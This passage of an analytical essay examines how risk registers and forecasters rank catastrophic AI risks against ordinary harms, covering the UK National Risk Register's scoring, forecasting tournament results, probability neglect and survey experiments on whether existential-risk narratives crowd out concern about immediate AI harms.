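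### The UK's risk register

Governments have compared unlike disasters for longer than AI companies have, so their record is some of the best evidence available. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published that July, is the latest public version of a classified assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

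Officials score each risk by its reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they should base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Scoring every risk this way prevents officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. But it leaves out the unlikely extremes that worried Weitzman, and a new danger has no historical precedent on which to base a scenario.

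They then score the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of impact: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives example levels for deaths and economic cost. The last column below shows the lowest cost at each level divided by the lowest number of deaths at that level.

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied price per death |
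|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2 | 9 to 40 | tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 | 41 to 200 | hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4 | 201 to 1,000 | billions | £5 million |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | tens of billions | £10 million |

The implied price of a life rises here as disasters get larger, whereas it fell a hundredfold across level 4 of the MIT rubric. But the top level here starts at only 1,001 deaths, so C would get the same score as an event with one two-thousandth as many deaths.

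Officials combine the seven scores into one. In 2021 they used the average, which Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told Parliament was not meaningful. Each level then represented ten times as much harm as the one below, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the average by only two sevenths of a level. An event that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for everything else would have averaged about 1.6, below an event that scored 2 throughout. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences now drive the score, which removes most of this bias against disasters that are severe in only one way.

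Beddington was giving evidence to a House of Lords committee, which published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in 2021. The committee concluded that the assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". It blamed the impact scores, the false confidence that a matrix can create, and a time horizon of only two years. The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, agreed about the horizon: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, defended the two-year horizon, arguing that longer forecasts are less certain.

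If every risk has a small, constant annual probability, shortening the time horizon lowers all the probabilities by about the same proportion and doesn't change their order. A two-year horizon mainly hides risks that are growing, such as the misuse of a technology that improves every year, so it is a bigger problem for assessing AI risks than for assessing earthquakes.

The government accepted many of the committee's recommendations, and by 2023 officials were assessing the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). They still use two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster, and plot both kinds of risk on one matrix. If an accident and an attack each have a 0.3% chance per year, the accident has about a 1.5% chance over five years and gets a likelihood score of 3, while the attack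 has a 0.6% chance over two years and gets a 2. Attacks such as C can therefore get lower likelihood scores than accidents with the same yearly chance.

### What happened to the forecasts

The coronavirus pandemic looks like clear proof that the register ranked catastrophes too low. In the 2017 edition, officials expected an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease, a category that included new coronaviruses, to kill up to 100 people in the UK. In a debate in the House of Lords (2023), a speaker compared that figure with some 211,000 deaths in the pandemic. Officials probably underestimated the risk because Britain had seen only a handful of cases of SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases.

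But officials had also given pandemic influenza the highest priority since 2010, and their scenario for it covered 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. Covid-19's death toll fell well within that range. They wrongly assumed that a very large pandemic would be influenza.

A high rank also did not lead to adequate preparation. In 2016 the government simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that its plans were not sufficient for a severe one. Karen Reddin, who took part, told the committee that Brexit competed for attention and there was a "lack of will" to apply the lessons. Moving C to the top of an organisation's list may likewise change nothing else.

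Some estimates err in the other direction. In July 2009 the UK published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and 457 people died. The figure could still have been sound for planning, since a worst case is not a forecast, but a critic who cites the 100 deaths should also cite the 65,000. Inquiries tend to follow disasters that officials underestimated, so the best-known cases are a biased sample.

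The 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull illustrates both kinds of error. The government had not fully appreciated the risk beforehand. Once the ash arrived, 300 European airports closed, which cost airlines $1.7 billion. The committee thought the closures showed how poor preparation can lead to an excessive response.

Testing the whole register would require comparing the probabilities for all its risks with what happened over several editions. The published bands make this possible in principle. The test would work for floods and strikes, but several decades of results would still be weak evidence about the rarest entries.

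AI catastrophe is not on this matrix at all. The register is for sudden emergencies, and the government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that it assesses by a separate method in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The reply, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed to AI's status as a chronic risk and to another department's AI risk register, which does include them. This means that somebody in government is examining the danger, but the public can't see how it ranks against a pandemic or a power cut. (The 2026 edition does have a new entry for interference in democracy, which is close to the invented company's risk D.)

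### Worst cases and probability neglect

A team can rank a risk too high by combining the size of its worst case with the probability of an ordinary one. The company gave B a 20% chance and a size of 2 million people. Suppose the 20% covers leaks of any size, and only one leak in twenty reaches 2 million people while the rest expose 20,000. Expected exposure is then 23,800 people a year, about one-seventeenth of the 400,000 implied by the company's figures. UK officials avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of the worst-case scenario itself, and a company that borrows their worst cases should do the same.

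People may also give the probability too little attention once they have it. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how, when a bad outcome provokes strong feelings, people focus on the outcome and react almost as strongly to a small chance of it as to a large one. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid either an electric shock or the loss of $20.

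| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the probability rose 99-fold, the typical payment rose 18-fold for the money but less than doubled for the shock. A deadly engineered disease is far more frightening than a shock, so a risk committee might well treat C much the same whether its probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Ranked by expected harm, C is at the top at 1 in 10,000 and at the bottom at 1 in 10 million.

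However, the experiment concerned hypothetical payments by individuals, and a committee with written estimates may do better. Some catastrophes also don't provoke strong feelings. People often go without insurance against floods they have never experienced, which suggests that they treat some small probabilities as zero. A slow loss of human control over institutions has no single frightening image, so committees could easily neglect it while they worry about pathogens.

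### What the forecasting tournament found

If specialists exaggerate the risk of catastrophes, people with a good forecasting record should give lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament that allowed this comparison. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, 89 of them experts and 80 of them superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Over four stages, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

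The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. The median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI were these:

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' figure is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about six times for 2100. The median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters gave roughly 3%, but that is the experts' figure.

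Months of argument did little to close the gap. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and the two groups again ended far apart. Disagreement that lasts through this much discussion probably comes from different views of the world rather than from one side missing a fact that the other knew.

The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a year or two. Their short-term forecasts on AI have underestimated its progress. The institute reported in 2025 that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But faster progress does not by itself imply more deaths, and the institute found no clear link between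 a person's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

### Why the Delphi panel's figures are so much higher

The experts in the Delphi study gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is about 61 times the tournament experts' figure and 2,150 times the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues warn that the comparison is difficult because their definition of catastrophe starts at a million deaths and the tournament's at 800 million.

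How much of the gap can the number of deaths explain? Suppose the chance of a disaster falls with its size according to a power law, where *a* sets how fast it falls:

P(more than x deaths) = k × x^(−a)

The chance of more than a million deaths is then 800^a times the chance of more than 800 million. If *a* is about 0.5, as it is for wars, the ratio is 28. That explains most of the gap with the tournament's experts, leaving a factor of about two, but it leaves a factor of 76 with the superforecasters. If AI disasters followed a steeper curve, with *a* at 1.15, the definition could explain the whole gap with the superforecasters, but nobody has the data to tell which curve is right.

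The panel's definition was also looser in that it included losses of more than $100 billion. Several hurricanes have each done that much damage, but no disaster in modern times has killed a tenth of humanity. An expert thinking of a financial crash may therefore not disagree with a forecaster thinking of mass death.

The Delphi study also reported means, while the tournament reported medians. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 10%. The panel's 21.5% is an estimate without added safeguards, an assumption the tournament's forecasters did not make. The panel's estimate with safeguards, 12%, is still 34 times the tournament experts' figure.

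The form may have raised the numbers further. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which gives catastrophe 20%. An expert who used only whole points could not have entered a chance between zero and 1%. This format works reasonably well for the likely outcomes of biased hiring, but poorly for a probability that might be 0.01%.

Two differences would instead make the tournament's forecasts higher. Its period began three years earlier and so covered more time, and its forecasts were for catastrophes from AI as a whole, while 21.5% is for one risk out of 24. But the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, and the panel had seen three more years of progress.

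Saeri and colleagues think that biases may have inflated their experts' judgments, but that the results broadly match those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard for a ranking, because a factor of ten is the gap between a 20% risk and a 2% risk, and most of the panel's 24 risks are much closer together. The panel's figures are probably too high as forecasts of a million deaths, though they may be reasonable for the much wider set of events that its definition covers.

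A narrower forecast is more useful for C. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most expected models to reach that level no earlier than 2030, but a test found that one already had. The experts thought safeguards on models and on the sale of synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

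These figures allow a rough check on the company's estimate. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and C involves 2 million deaths. If epidemics follow the curve for wars, one 20 times larger is about 4.5 times rarer, which gives roughly 1 in 370 a year for all AI models together. The company's assumed 1 in 10,000 would be one part in 27 of that. Safeguards or a steeper curve would lower the figure, but it would have to fall 16-fold before C dropped below A, so the matrix very probably ranked C too low. This evidence does not justify ranking every imaginable catastrophe first, since most have no comparable estimate.

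### Does catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Even a correct rank for C could do damage if it drew attention away from A. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various AI risks concerned them.

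The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every condition, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

The sample was large, and random assignment means that the headlines caused the difference. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the result, points out that Hoes publicly called the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom", so a bias in favour of them is unlikely to explain the result. The main weakness is that participants read only a few headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage. The experiments also can't show whether newspapers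 that run more stories about extinction run fewer about discrimination.

No direct replication or contrary experiment seems to have followed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of how to engage the public with AI policy. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction may motivate people too little to displace much of their concern about other harms. But they were looking for effective messages and did not test whether one worry reduces another.

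None of this settles how an organisation divides its staff among risks. A survey respondent can be very worried about ten things at once, because rating one highly doesn't require rating another lower. The invented company has ten engineers, so moving three of them to C leaves three fewer for A, B and D, however concerned everyone remains about discrimination.

Whether work on catastrophic risks displaces work on other harms depends on where the resources come from. A company might hire new staff to meet a threshold for biological misuse, or it might move staff from product development. Some work also serves several risks, since better monitoring of a model could catch both a leak and an attempt to build a weapon. The limited evidence on organisations doesn't suggest that catastrophic risks are the main competitor for resources. In McKinsey's survey, the share working on fairness fell in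 the same year that the share working on inaccuracy rose. If anything displaced fairness work there, it was more likely work on inaccuracy than work on extinction risk.

To find out, researchers would need data on the staff time and money companies spent on each harm before and after adopting catastrophe thresholds, and the same data from similar companies that didn't adopt them. Companies don't publish this data. A cheaper option is an experiment that gives risk managers the headlines Hoes and Gilardi used, then asks them to divide ten engineers among A, B, C and D. Unlike the survey's respondents, the managers could not give more to one harm without giving less to another.
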